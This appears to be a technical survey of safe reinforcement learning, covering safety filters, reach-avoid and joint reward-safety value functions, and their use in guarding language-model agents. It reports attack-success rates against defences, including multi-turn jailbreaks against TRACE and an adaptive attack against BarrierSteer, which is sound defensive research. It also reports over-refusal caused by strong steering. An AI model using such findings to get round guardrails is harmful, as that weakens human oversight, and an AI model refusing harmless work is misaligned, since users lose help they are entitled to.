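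The table lists four ways researchers have combined the two kinds of objective, and what each guarantees if the program can compute all values exactly.

| Design | How it works | Guarantee with exact values |
|---|---|---|
| Safety filter | Replaces the task policy's unsafe actions | Safety, and the best safe reward if the policy trains with the filter |
| Minimum-cost reach-avoid | Looks for the cheapest successful policy | Success at the lowest cost, in deterministic systems |
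| Combined reach and avoid goals | Counts a success only if every goal is met | The sign of the value shows whether success is possible |
| Joint value | Caps the task value with a safety value | Safety and the best safe reward, under further conditions |

### Overriding the task policy

A safety filter checks each action before the system carries it out. Let Q(s, a) be the lowest safety margin that results if the system takes action a in state s and then acts as safely as possible. A common filter uses this rule:

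- If Q(s, a) is zero or more for the proposed action, carry it out.
- Otherwise, carry out the action with the highest Q instead.

Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, call a filter perfect if it changes an action only when that action could take the system out of the viability kernel, and always replaces it with one that could not. If the next state is random, an action is allowed only if every possible next state lies in the kernel, however unlikely.

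The rule does not depend on the task, so the same filter can protect a delivery policy, a racing policy or a human driver. A designer can also retrain the task policy without proving safety again.

The drawback is that the filter acts late and abruptly. A car driving towards a wall at 20 metres per second may hold its speed until the wall is 40 metres away, when the filter applies the brakes fully. The barrier condition in the earlier example required some braking at 50 metres. Oh and colleagues note that a task policy that doesn't account for the filter may keep proposing unsafe actions, so control switches back and forth between the policy and the filter, which engineers call chattering. Rao and colleagues consider such jerky interventions especially undesirable when a person shares control with the system.

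A policy trained without the filter may also choose badly among the safe actions, because it was trained as if it could later take actions that the filter will block. Rao and colleagues measured this on a system small enough to solve exactly. A point on a line had to stay between −1 and 1, but the reward, which was at most 1 per step, was highest at 1.2. With an exact filter, the point never left this range, but its total reward was on average 0.452 below that of the best safe policy. Choosing the safe action with the highest task value instead reduced the shortfall to 0.301.

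Training the task policy with the filter in place removes this shortfall in theory. Oh and colleagues prove that the best policy in the filtered system then earns as much as the best safe policy. The argument has two parts:

1. Any policy is safe when a perfect filter checks its actions, so no filtered policy can earn more than the best safe one.
2. A perfect filter never changes the actions of a safe policy, so the best safe policy earns its full reward in the filtered system too.

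The same reasoning applies to approximate solutions. If the learned policy scores within ε of the best score in the filtered system, it also scores within ε of the best safe score. An ordinary algorithm for the cumulative objective can therefore learn the policy, and the system stays in the kernel throughout training. In tests on Safety Gymnasium, Oh and colleagues recorded no violations during training, and the final reward matched or exceeded that of unfiltered learners.

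The theorem assumes that the filter is perfect and that the agent starts inside the kernel. A filter based on a learned safety value can let a dangerous action through or block a harmless one. Blocking too many actions lowers reward but not safety. Yun and colleagues, for example, prove only that their method finds the best policy among those their learned backup can certify.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee smooth behaviour. The reward depends on the action the system carries out, so a policy loses no reward by proposing an unsafe action that the filter turns into a good one. A designer who wants the filter to intervene less often has to reward that separately.

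### The cheapest way to succeed

A filter keeps the system safe, but it does not make it arrive. So and colleagues instead require the system to reach the target without failing, and minimise the total cost up to the moment of arrival. Their method, Reach Constrained Proximal Policy Optimization (RC-PPO), turns this into a plain reaching task by adding two variables to the state:

- **A failure flag f**, which is a positive constant C until the system enters the failure set and −C from then on.
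- **A remaining budget z**, which starts at a chosen value and falls by the cost of each step.

Under this report's sign conventions, the payoff is the maximum over t of min{lₜ, fₜ, zₜ}. It is zero or more exactly when, at some step, the system is in the target, has not failed so far and has not exceeded its budget. The lowest possible cost of success is the smallest starting budget for which some policy can make the payoff zero or more.

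For the robot with two routes, a budget of 40 allows either route, a budget of 20 allows only the slow one, and a budget of 5 allows neither. The lowest sufficient budget is 10, the cost of the slow route. Sauté RL also keeps the remaining budget in the state, but there the designer sets the limit in advance. RC-PPO finds it in two phases:

1. It trains one policy and one value function for many budgets, drawing a new starting budget at random for each run. It uses a discounted equation, as Hsu and colleagues do.
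2. It replaces the random policy with its most likely actions and adjusts the value function to match. For each state, it then searches for the lowest budget with a value of zero or more. A second network can learn the results of this search in advance.

So and colleagues tested RC-PPO on simulated tasks, including a pendulum, a drone in wind and a fixed-wing aircraft. When the other methods received a reward only for reaching the goal, they rarely reached it. With extra rewards for getting closer, some reached it about as often as RC-PPO, but RC-PPO's cumulative cost was up to 57 per cent lower.

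The savings came from different behaviour in each task. The pendulum swung back and forth to build up energy, which took longer but used less effort. The drone flew downwind first and arrived sooner, which also saved energy because staying in the air uses it.

Choosing weights for arrival, failure and cost in an ordinary reward does not always give the same results. When So and colleagues tried many combinations of weights with PPO, RC-PPO outperformed the best trade-offs those combinations achieved. They also prove that in one simple problem no choice of weights or cost threshold gives the best policy.

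Discounting is one way in which this can happen. Suppose the robot pays for its whole route at the start and gets a reward R on arrival, with γ = 0.99. From its usual starting point, it prefers the slow, cheap route only if

0.99⁵⁰R − 10 > 0.99¹⁰R − 30

which requires R to be below about 67. From a second starting point, the only route takes 10 steps and costs 100. The robot sets off only if 0.99¹⁰R is more than 100, which requires R to be above about 111. No single R gives the right behaviour from both places. Without discounting, any R above 100 would.

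RC-PPO's theory applies only to deterministic systems. Oswin So and colleagues found that it still had the lowest costs when they added noise to the controls, but they have no proof for that case. Because of the failure flag, a policy that crashes can also have the same value as one that stays safe if no available policy reaches the goal within the budget.

### The cheapest way to succeed often enough

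In a random system, success may be impossible to guarantee, so Pan and colleagues require a success probability of at least p. In states where some policy can meet this requirement, their algorithm, Reach-Avoid Probability-Constrained Policy Optimization (RAPCPO), minimises cost subject to it. In other states, it maximises the probability of success.

A reach-avoid probability certificate is a function that is never higher than a given policy's true probability of success. A simple one is 1 in the target, 0 in the failure set, and γ times the average value of the next state everywhere else. It gives a learner little information, because every value outside the target stays at zero until the learner first reaches the target.

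Pan and colleagues therefore use a second equation. With larger values safer, it reads

V(s) = min{g(s), max{l(s), γ × average of V(s′)}}

Here M is a positive number, g is −M in the failure set and M elsewhere, and l is M in the target and negative elsewhere. The designer can make l rise as the system approaches the target, which gives the program useful feedback before the system first reaches it. This placement of γ makes the update a contraction, as in the equation of El-Hajj and colleagues.

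Whenever V(s) is positive, the probability of success is at least V(s)/M. Because l is negative outside the target, a positive value can come only from the value M in the target, propagated back through the averages. Discounting and any chance of failure both reduce it.

The certificate can be much too low. For the robot with a risky 1-step route and a safe 20-step route, the certified probability at γ = 0.99 is 0.99 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.792 for the short route and 0.99²⁰ = 0.818 for the long one.

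| Route | True probability | Certified, V/M | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.9 | 0.792 | 0.8 |
| Long | 1 | 0.818 | 1 |

If the designer requires p = 0.85, both routes meet the requirement, but the certificate confirms neither. This is what Pan and colleagues mean by calling their condition sufficient but not necessary. A γ closer to 1 would correct the long route's figure. The short route's figure would still not exceed 0.8, because the average counts failure as −M rather than zero.

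The last column divides V/M by a compensation factor to remove the effect of a long journey. The factor is the average of γᵀ over successful trajectories, where T is the arrival time. RAPCPO was developed from a certificate, but it trains on the corrected estimate, which Pan and colleagues do not treat as a certified bound. The trained policy has no certificate because a network has to learn the factor from successful runs, and if its estimate of the factor is too low, the corrected probability is too high.

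At each update, the algorithm aims to raise the chance of success in states where the corrected estimate is below p, and to both raise that chance and lower cost in all other states. If the changes for these two goals conflict, it removes from each the part that works against the other. Pan and colleagues prove that training converges to a locally optimal policy for this substitute objective.

The two certificate equations were compared in the same algorithm with the same amount of training. The table shows how often the system reached its goal safely with each one.

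| Task | Simple equation | Second equation |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, noisy | 43.9% | 79.9% |
| Hopper, noisy | 32.2% | 94.3% |
| PointGoal | 45.3% | 78.2% |
| FixedWing | 47.1% | 87.6% |

RAPCPO had lower costs and higher success rates than every other method tested, including RC-PPO, on HalfCheetah (a simulated two-legged runner) and Hopper (a simulated one-legged robot). Both tasks added random noise to the robot's actions. With equal training on the deterministic tasks, RAPCPO reached the goal more often than RC-PPO in PointGoal (78.5 versus 62.3 per cent) and FixedWing (88.7 versus 74.0 per cent). The two were about equal on the pendulum.

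Pan and colleagues set p to 0.5 in these experiments, but success rates were far higher. They attribute this to how the updates combine lower cost with a higher chance of success. The value of p is therefore a poor guide to the trained policy's actual success rate.

The value of p still matters, as a test on Hopper showed. At p = 0, the robot hardly moved, so it incurred almost no cost but rarely reached the goal. Between 0.1 and 0.7, it usually reached the goal at moderate cost. From 0.8 upwards, the cost rose sharply while the success rate barely increased.

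### Safe after arrival, and more than one target

Both minimum-cost methods stop keeping track of safety once the system arrives. Sharpless and colleagues study a task called reach-always-avoid, in which the system must reach the target at some point and never fail, before or afterwards. Its payoff is

min{highest target margin, lowest safety margin}

taken over the whole trajectory. The longer version of trajectory B, which failed after it arrived but still counted as a reach-avoid success, now scores −4.

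They prove that this task can be solved in two familiar steps:

1. Solve the safety problem, which gives a safety value for every state.
2. Solve a reach-avoid problem in which the smaller of l(s) and the safety value replaces the target margin l(s).

Reaching the target now counts as success only if the system can stay safe forever from the state in which it arrives. The car that crosses its target line just before hitting the wall therefore no longer succeeds. The method for reach-avoid-stay problems described earlier is similar, but it also requires the system to remain in the target.

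The second task, reach-reach, is to visit two targets in either order. Solving each separately is not enough, because a robot with fuel for one trip can reach either target but not both. Let V₁(s) and V₂(s) be the highest margins that the system can achieve for the two targets from state s. The combined problem is then a single reaching task with the target margin

max{min{l₁, V₂}, min{l₂, V₁}}

Reaching the first target therefore counts only if the second is still within reach, and vice versa.

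Policies for these tasks need some memory. If the two targets lie at opposite ends of a corridor, a policy that always takes the same action in the middle can visit only one of them. Sharpless and colleagues therefore add two numbers to the state. In the first task these are the best target margin and the worst safety margin so far, and in the second they are the best margin so far for each target. They prove that no further information about the past would help.

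The DOHJ-PPO algorithm learns the simpler values and the combined one at the same time. It starts the practice runs for the simpler tasks in states that the combined policy has visited, so that the pure safety policy doesn't learn only about states that are irrelevant to the task.

Sharpless and colleagues tested the algorithm on both tasks with four simulated systems, including an F-16 aircraft that had to enter a block of airspace without crashing afterwards. Its success rate was the highest or second-highest in every test against ten other methods. Most methods often achieved one of the two goals, but few often achieved both.

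The theorems assume deterministic dynamics. With random dynamics, the algorithm averages over outcomes at each step, and averaging minimums does not give the same result as taking the minimum of an average. Sharpless and colleagues added noise to the runner's movement to test how much this matters. On reach-always-avoid, DOHJ-PPO's best result was 8 to 22 per cent ahead of the next method's at noise levels up to moderate, but every method did equally badly at the highest level. On reach-reach, its lead was more than 30 per cent at all but one noise level. These figures come from the best of three training runs, so they are weak evidence of how reliable training is.

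Without an opponent, we can solve a two-part task, such as reaching one target and then another, by solving the second part first and using its value in the target margin of the first, as above. With an opponent, this method can fail. In *Exact Decomposition of Value Functions for Two-Player Games in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, Hirsch, Sharpless and Herbert (2026) give a counterexample and prove that the method works if delaying the switch between the parts never makes the whole task easier.

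The payoff for the whole task and the two-step solution can differ because the payoff is calculated in hindsight, using the best switching time for the trajectory that actually occurred. The two-step solution requires the controller to be able to win from the state where it switches, whatever the opponent does next. If waiting never helps, the earliest possible switch is always best, and hindsight makes no difference. This condition holds when the second part is to reach more targets before the same deadline under constraints that are no stricter than before. *Exact Decomposition of Adversarial Dual-Objective Value Functions* (2026) applies decompositions with an opponent to drug dosing.

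Hirsch and colleagues also propose a building block called the generalized reach-avoid task. The system succeeds if it reaches the target before a deadline or is in a second set when the deadline arrives, provided it has not failed up to that point. If there is no target and the second set contains every non-failure state, this becomes the plain avoid task. The earlier example of a point on a line, which succeeded by entering an interval or by ending below 1, was such a task.

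Longer instructions can combine many such parts. Sharpless, So and colleagues (2026) prove in *Bellman Value Decomposition for Task Logic in Safe Optimal Control* that the value of a complex task written in temporal logic can be split into a graph of simpler values. *Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (2026) describes how hard it is to extend the two-objective approach to tasks that repeat forever, such as a patrol that must keep returning to a target without failing on the way.

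All these methods make the definition of success stricter or more elaborate, but they do not minimise energy or collect reward. A designer who also cares about energy or reward still needs a cost term or one of the other designs.

### One value for reward and safety

Rao and colleagues put reward and safety into a single value function. Without randomness or an opponent, their joint Bellman equation is

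Q(s, a) = (1 − γ)min{r, Kg(s)} + γ min{r + max over a′ of Q(s′, a′), KY(s, a)}

Y(s, a) is the safety value of taking action a and then following the policy that picks the action with the highest Q. It therefore measures the safety of the policy the program is learning, not of a separate backup policy. The constant K scales the safety margin to make it comparable with a sum of rewards, which must not be negative.

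If the safety terms are large, neither minimum has any effect, and the right-hand side becomes (1 − γ)r + γ(r + max Q) = r + γ max Q, as in the usual equation for cumulative reward. If the action leads to failure, Y is negative and makes the joint value negative too, however much reward the action would earn. Safe actions have values of zero or more, so the policy prefers them.

Choosing K is the hard part. Suppose two policies are both safe. The first earns a reward of 1 at every step, so its task value is 100 at γ = 0.99, but its lowest safety margin is only 0.05. The second has a task value of 40 and a lowest margin of 0.5.

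| | Joint value, K = 100 | Joint value, K = 2,020 |
|---|---|---|
| First policy | 4.96 | 100 |
| Second policy | 40 | 40 |

At K = 100, the first policy's cap is 100 × 0.05 = 5, so the agent picks the second policy and gives up 60 points of reward for clearance it does not need. An action with a safety value of −0.1 already has a joint value below −9 at this K, so staying safe requires a much smaller K than getting the best reward.

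Rao and colleagues prove that the cap never interferes with safe behaviour if K is at least

(2 − γ)R/[(1 − γ)δ]

where R is the highest reward per step and δ is the margin of the safe policy that comes closest to the edge of the kernel. For R = 1 and δ = 0.05, this gives the 2,020 in the table. If safe policies can come arbitrarily close to the edge, no finite K is guaranteed to be enough, though under a further condition the loss shrinks to zero as K grows.

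### Two learning speeds

Y is the safety value of the current policy, which comes from Q, and Q in turn depends on Y. With either one fixed, the update for the other is a contraction. But a tiny change in Q can change which action is best, and Y then jumps to the safety value of a different policy.

Rao and colleagues handle this by updating Y faster than Q. In the theory, the ratio of Q's learning rate to Y's shrinks to zero, so Y can settle before the policy changes much. They prove that the values then converge to those of a policy that stays in the kernel and earns the most reward possible there.

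The proof covers finite systems in which the learner stores a separate value for every combination of state, action and disturbance. It assumes that the safety estimate is clearly negative for actions that leave the kernel, and that learning settles near values that rank safe actions above unsafe ones. It does not cover the neural version, JointSAC, in which the safety network learns at twice the rate of the joint network. Rao and colleagues state that the approximation breaks the strict safety guarantee.

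The point-on-a-line problem, solved without neural networks, illustrates how much K matters. The table shows how far each method's total reward fell below that of the best safe policy. No method had any violations.

| Method | Average shortfall | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Least-restrictive filter | 0.452 | 0.820 |
| Best safe action by task value | 0.301 | 0.507 |
| Joint value, K = 1,000 | 5.615 | 11.204 |
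| Joint value, K = 10,000 | 0.541 | 3.039 |
| Joint value, K = 20,000 | 0 | 0 |

The joint value was optimal at the largest K, but at K = 10,000 it was still worse than an ordinary filter. A neural network may not train stably with such a large K. Rao and colleagues used values from 200 to 1,200 for their robots, choosing the highest that caused neither violations nor unstable training. In a separate test with values up to 2,000, reward generally rose with K, but training for the Walker2d robot became unstable when K was too high.

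### Tests on eleven simulated robots

The main comparison used three standard balance and walking tasks and eight tasks with a speed limit. In each, a second learner pushed the robot to make it fall or break the limit. Rao and colleagues tested a least-restrictive filter and three methods for constrained Markov decision processes: PPO-Lagrangian, SAC-Lagrangian and PCPO, which corrects each policy update to bring it back within the cost limit. They trained every method five times and ran 300 test episodes per training run. Each table entry gives the average reward, then the average number of unsafe steps per episode.

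| Task | JointSAC | Filter | PPO-Lagrangian | SAC-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,267; 0.03 | 1,170; 0 | 1,074; 0.97 | 755; 0.40 |
| Walker2d | 2,870; 0 | 973; 0 | 3,963; 0.25 | 701; 0.27 |
| Inverted pendulum | 999; 0 | 1,000; 0 | 506; 0.60 | 1,000; 0 |
| Ant, speed limit (v0) | 941; 0 | 674; 0.05 | 113; 0.89 | 1,252; 0.12 |
| HalfCheetah, speed limit (v0) | 1,783; 0 | 986; 0.01 | 2,214; 152.87 | 2,256; 0.15 |
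| Walker2d, speed limit (v1) | 2,057; 0.02 | 576; 0.21 | 1,178; 1.52 | 433; 0.60 |

JointSAC's average cost rounded to zero on seven of the eleven tasks and was at most 0.03 on the others. Its reward was higher than the filter's on every task except the pendulum, where both were close to the maximum. At least one other method got a higher reward than JointSAC on five tasks. One of these was the pendulum, where the higher reward came with no increase in average cost. On the other four, the methods with higher rewards were less safe.

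In the tasks without a speed limit, a fall ends the episode, so the average cost is roughly the share of episodes that end in a fall. PPO-Lagrangian earned the highest reward on Walker2d but fell in about a quarter of its episodes. JointSAC fell in about 3 per cent of its Hopper episodes, while the filter never fell. Judging by the spread of the results, PPO-Lagrangian's cost of 152.87 on HalfCheetah came almost entirely from one of its five training runs.

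The comparison may favour JointSAC in two ways. The filter was applied to a task policy that had learned without regard to safety, but Oh and colleagues recommend training with the filter in place, which might have earned much more reward. The Lagrangian methods had a cost limit of zero, which they handle badly, and they might have done better with a small positive limit.

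## Does the distinction apply to language-model agents?

A language model is a policy in the sense used so far. Its state is the prompt plus everything written since, and its action is the next token (a word or part of a word). An agent built on such a model can also act outside the conversation, for example by buying goods or steering a vehicle. Both objectives therefore apply to it, but developers mostly use the cumulative one. Since 2025, researchers have also trained safety values for language models. These have done well in some tests, but most of the proofs behind them do not extend to the text that a real model produces.

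### Safety as part of the score

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model trains to get a high average score from the reward model. A penalty discourages it from moving too far from its original behaviour. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), every token has a score of zero except the last, which receives the score for the whole response. The objective is still an expected sum of rewards.

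The simplest way to include safety is to add terms to the reward. *TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026) does this to defend a model against users who spread a harmful request over several innocent-looking messages. Before each reply, the model lists signs of manipulation, rates the danger from 1 to 5, and decides whether to answer, answer cautiously or refuse. The reward is a weighted sum, with weights of 0.5 for an appropriate and consistent reply, 0.3 for the danger rating and 0.2 for the signs of manipulation.

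Averaged across seven attack methods, attacks succeeded 14.5 per cent of the time against TRACE, compared with 74.9 per cent against the undefended model and 31.4 per cent against the best of six other defences. One of the six was a learned barrier function for conversations, so a well-designed reward can outperform a method built on safe sets. The comparison may favour TRACE, because five of the seven attack methods were also used to produce its training conversations.

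### Safety as a limit on the average

A helpfulness score is a poor measure of safety. *BeaverTails* (2023), which introduced a dataset of human safety judgements, reports no significant correlation between the two. *Safe RLHF* therefore trains a separate cost model. As *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) explains, the cost model learns from two kinds of label: which of two responses is safer, and whether each one is safe. The second kind trains the model to give unsafe responses a cost above zero and safe ones a cost below zero, so zero marks the boundary between safe and unsafe, as it does for a safety margin.

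However, the training problem is a constrained Markov decision process, which limits only the average cost. Suppose the limit is 0, a safe response has a cost of −2, and a harmful one has a cost of 10. A model that responds harmfully to one prompt in ten has an average cost of −0.8, which meets the limit. A model that does so for one prompt in six also meets it, with an average cost of exactly 0.

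*Safe RLHF* trains on the reward minus λ times the cost, and adjusts λ using a moving average of recent costs. Several successors keep the limit on average cost. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the method to models that also process images, and *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) aims to reduce training memory. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model's weights unchanged and trades reward against cost while the model generates text. The same paper describes two methods that change the constraint itself. HC-RLHF requires a guarantee that holds with high confidence, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs.

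### Recovering instead of refusing

Developers often add a guardrail, a separate component that blocks an agent's output if it looks unsafe. But blocking can be dangerous too. If a car is heading for an obstacle and the guardrail blocks the agent's steering command, the car crashes.

In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) instead build ReGuard, a safety filter for agents. They treat the agent and its surroundings as one dynamical system. The agent observes the world through text, such as a web page or a description of the road. ReGuard is a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, and its internal encoding of recent observations and actions serves as the state.

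The safety margin comes from outcomes in the world, not from the wording of the agent's output. In driving, it is the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge. In shopping, it is the user's budget minus the total in the cart. ReGuard tries actions in a simulator and learns from these margins. It uses the discounted safety equation, or the reach-avoid equation of Hsu and colleagues when there is also a goal to reach.

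A language model normally scores every possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities. Pandya and colleagues train these scores to be safety values. The world doesn't change until the agent finishes its action, so every token before the last keeps the old margin and has no discount. The last token has a new margin and a discount factor of 0.99.

With a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, such training can easily produce gibberish. RLHF's usual remedy, a penalty for moving away from the original model, would change the safety values, so zero would no longer separate safe from unsafe. ReGuard chooses only from the most likely tokens, which together make up 90 per cent of the original model's probability. When it writes whole sentences, it also mixes the original model's scores with the safety values. The policy that produces those sentences therefore differs from the one whose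 safety value ReGuard learned.

ReGuard follows the usual rule for a safety filter and replaces the agent's proposed action with its own only when the proposed action has a safety value of zero or less. It needs only the agent's observations and proposed actions, so the same filter can protect different models.

### Driving, shopping and giving advice

In the driving test, a simulated car moves at constant speed past two obstacles, and the language model chooses left, right or straight ahead. Pandya and colleagues first let each system drive by itself. The exact-state controller was a small neural network that learned with the same reach-avoid method as ReGuard but received the car's true position and heading instead of text.

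| Driver | Reached goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Exact-state controller | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| Llama 1B, trained to copy that controller | 81.9% | 16.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Llama 1B, trained on a language model's judgements | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

The GPT models were not trained on the task, so their results are weak evidence about the objective. The comparison with the fourth row is more informative because both systems started from the same small model. Training on real outcomes worked much better than training on another model's assessment of whether an action was safe.

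ReGuard was less reliable at warning than at driving. It had rated as safe 44 per cent of the actions after which its own recovery policy failed. Discounting makes exact reach-avoid values too low, so these overestimates must come from errors in learning.

The researchers then used ReGuard to protect language models of three sizes, and it gave the highest success rate with each. They compared it with Llama Guard, a widely used safety classifier, which they had retrained for driving. Llama Guard had the lowest failure rate, but only because the simulation stopped whenever it raised an alarm. The car reached its goal no more often than it did without a guardrail.

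Adding a separate recovery policy to Llama Guard barely helped. Llama Guard's training labels recorded only whether the next step would cause a crash, so its warnings came too late for the recovery policy to prevent one. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) makes the same criticism of guardrails that judge each token or step by itself.

In the shopping test, the agent could remove up to five items before checkout to bring the cart under $50. ReGuard and GPT-4o each succeeded with seven of the eight starting carts, and ReGuard's untrained base model succeeded with five. With so few carts, a difference of two is weak evidence. The test measured only the final total, not whether the remaining items were what the user needed.

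In the third test, Llama-3.1-8B simulated a person at the wheel. ReGuard could only give advice, and only when the person's intended action looked dangerous. One version of the person had no special instructions, and the other followed advice only if it sounded urgent.

| Simulated driver | Success alone | Success with ReGuard | Failure alone | Failure with ReGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instructions | 44.9% | 64.2% | 54.7% | 25.4% |
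| Needs urgency | 26.4% | 41.6% | 67.8% | 57.1% |

ReGuard intervened in 62 and 72 per cent of steps respectively. But its prompt contained the correct steering action, computed by the exact-state controller, so the test measures how well it can persuade, not whether it can find a way out of danger. When it gave advice at every step, its success rates were 84.9 and 53.3 per cent. The base model without safety training had rates of 82.4 and 42.9 per cent, so the training helped mainly with the driver who needed urgent advice.

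### Steering the text itself

A chatbot's harm may lie in its text, where the margin has no obvious unit like metres or dollars. Researchers usually use a classifier's score instead, as *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) does for robots with cameras.

Karnik and Bansal (2025), in *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, define a margin as 0.5 minus the probability that the text is offensive, as estimated by a classifier trained on tweets. They learn to predict the lowest margin that will occur if the language model continues undisturbed and always picks its most likely token. If the predicted margin is too low, their program tries small changes to the model's internal state and applies the one with the highest predicted margin.

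On Llama2-7b, the monitor flagged 98.5 per cent of unsafe responses but also 25 per cent of safe ones. If 14 per cent of responses are unsafe, about six in ten flagged responses are safe. Steering made 73.1 per cent of that model's unsafe responses safe, compared with 48.4 per cent for the best earlier method, but it also made the responses less coherent. For example, one included a request to imagine being in the shoes of a snowstorm.

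The same classifier supplied both the training signal and the test result, so these figures measure how well steering produces text that the classifier passes. The classifier could pass dangerous instructions if they were politely worded.

*BarrierSteer* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) trains classifiers on a model's internal states and uses them as control barrier functions. For the car, the barrier condition was hard to meet because brakes have limited power. Here the program can change the internal state directly, with no fixed limit on how much. The hard part is learning a boundary that matches harmful text. Each training label covers a whole response, so the harmless opening words of a harmful response are also labeled unsafe.

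The table shows how often attacks succeeded without and with BarrierSteer. The standard attacks used the same nine methods as in training but requested different kinds of harm. The adaptive attack was new and adjusted to the defence.

| Model | Standard attacks | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5% → 0% | 70% → 53% |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2% → 0.8% | 74% → 19.6% |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1% → 1.3% | 72% → 1.6% |
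| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9% → 0.7% | 62% → 24.8% |

The models mostly kept their general ability, although Qwen2-1.5B's score on a mathematics test fell from 24.9 to 13.0 per cent. Stronger steering cut the adaptive attack's success rate on that model to 2.7 per cent, but it also made the model refuse 76.9 per cent of harmless requests in a test of over-refusal. Tran and colleagues say that their guarantee depends on the learned barriers being correct and is not a worst-case guarantee for the text.

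### What can still be proved

*Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) uses a probability instead of a margin. Its value V is the chance that the unmodified model will complete the current text safely. The filter removes every next token whose V is below a threshold c and leaves the relative probabilities of the others unchanged.

If the values are exact and the prompt's V is at least c, this filter never produces an unsafe response. The current V is the average of V over the possible next tokens, so at least one token has a V at least as high, and the filter always has a token it can allow. Once the response is complete, V is either 0 or 1, so any positive threshold excludes an unsafe ending.

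Einbinder and colleagues also limit unnecessary interventions. If every prompt has a probability p of a safe response, the filter interferes with at most a fraction

[c/(1 − c)] × [(1 − p)/p]

of the responses that would have been safe anyway. For p = 0.95, that is 5.3 per cent at c = 0.5 and 21 per cent at c = 0.8.

In practice, a filter has to learn V, and then neither guarantee holds automatically. The researchers restore the limit on unnecessary interventions by choosing c with conformal calibration on a set of safe responses, but this does not restore the guarantee that responses are safe.

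Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, adapt Sauté RL, which adds the remaining cost budget to the state. They prove that when exceeding the budget carries an infinite penalty, an optimal policy with finite expected cost stays within the budget with probability 1. Their program, InferenceGuard, approximates that policy with a finite penalty, a limited search over continuations and, in one version, a learned value estimate. It kept 91.04 per cent of Alpaca-7B's responses within budget, short of the ideal policy's probability of 1, and 100 per cent of responses from Beaver-7B-v3, which had already had safety training.

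Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026) prove in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* that a classifier's score stays at least a set distance from its threshold if it starts far enough away. Their proof covers an idealised language model whose layers form a continuous process. It leaves out separate layers, rounding errors and random token choice, and they state that it does not apply to the behaviour of a deployed model.

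Even a valid safety guarantee for one reply weakens over a conversation. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) multiplies the guaranteed safety probabilities of successive turns. A guarantee of 0.95 per turn falls to 0.60 after 10 turns and 0.08 after 50. Guaranteeing 0.9 after 50 turns by this method would require about 0.998 per turn.

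Testing has a similar problem, because one safe reply is weak evidence about the others the model might have produced. In *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026) therefore build a tree of possible continuations, use a classifier to label the endings, and calculate the probability of reaching a harmful one within a fixed length. The calculation is exact for the tree, but the classifier can mislabel endings.

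### When there is no simulator

For text alone, the state is the prompt and the tokens so far, so it is fully known. An agent's state also includes things the agent cannot see, such as what a user intends or what will happen to a file after the agent sends it. Pandya and colleagues note that a cautious guardrail would have to be safe in every situation that fits its observations, but for simplicity they assume the encoding identifies a single situation.

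ReGuard also needs a simulator that includes failures such as car crashes and overspent budgets. Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that many tasks have no simulator with reliable safety outcomes. One substitute is a language model that predicts what an action will lead to. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on office-style digital tasks and simulated household tasks. The table compares agents without predictions to agents whose actions a guardrail could block and send back for revision. The first two columns are scores out of 100 for the digital tasks, and the last is the share of household tasks that the agent completed with confirmed safety.

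| Model | Following safety rules | Completing tasks | Safe household tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0% → 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4% → 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3% → 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5% → 26.0% |

Blocking improved rule-following for all four models, but safe completion of household tasks rose for only one. The digital tasks used about 6.3 times as many tokens. Predictions became less reliable further ahead, where a guardrail most depends on them. Zhao and colleagues deliberately corrupted the predictions and found that safety gains could persist, so some of the benefit did not depend on accurate predictions. The results show that a language model's predictions are not yet a good replacement for a simulator, but they are not direct evidence against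 ReGuard, because these guardrails had no safety value trained on outcomes.

Even with a simulator, someone would still have to decide which outcomes count as failures. ReGuard's failure set is fixed before training, so a filter trained to keep a cart under $50 is not trained to stop an agent from giving the user's card number to a fraudulent shop. Pandya and colleagues leave it to future work to let users change safety requirements after training.
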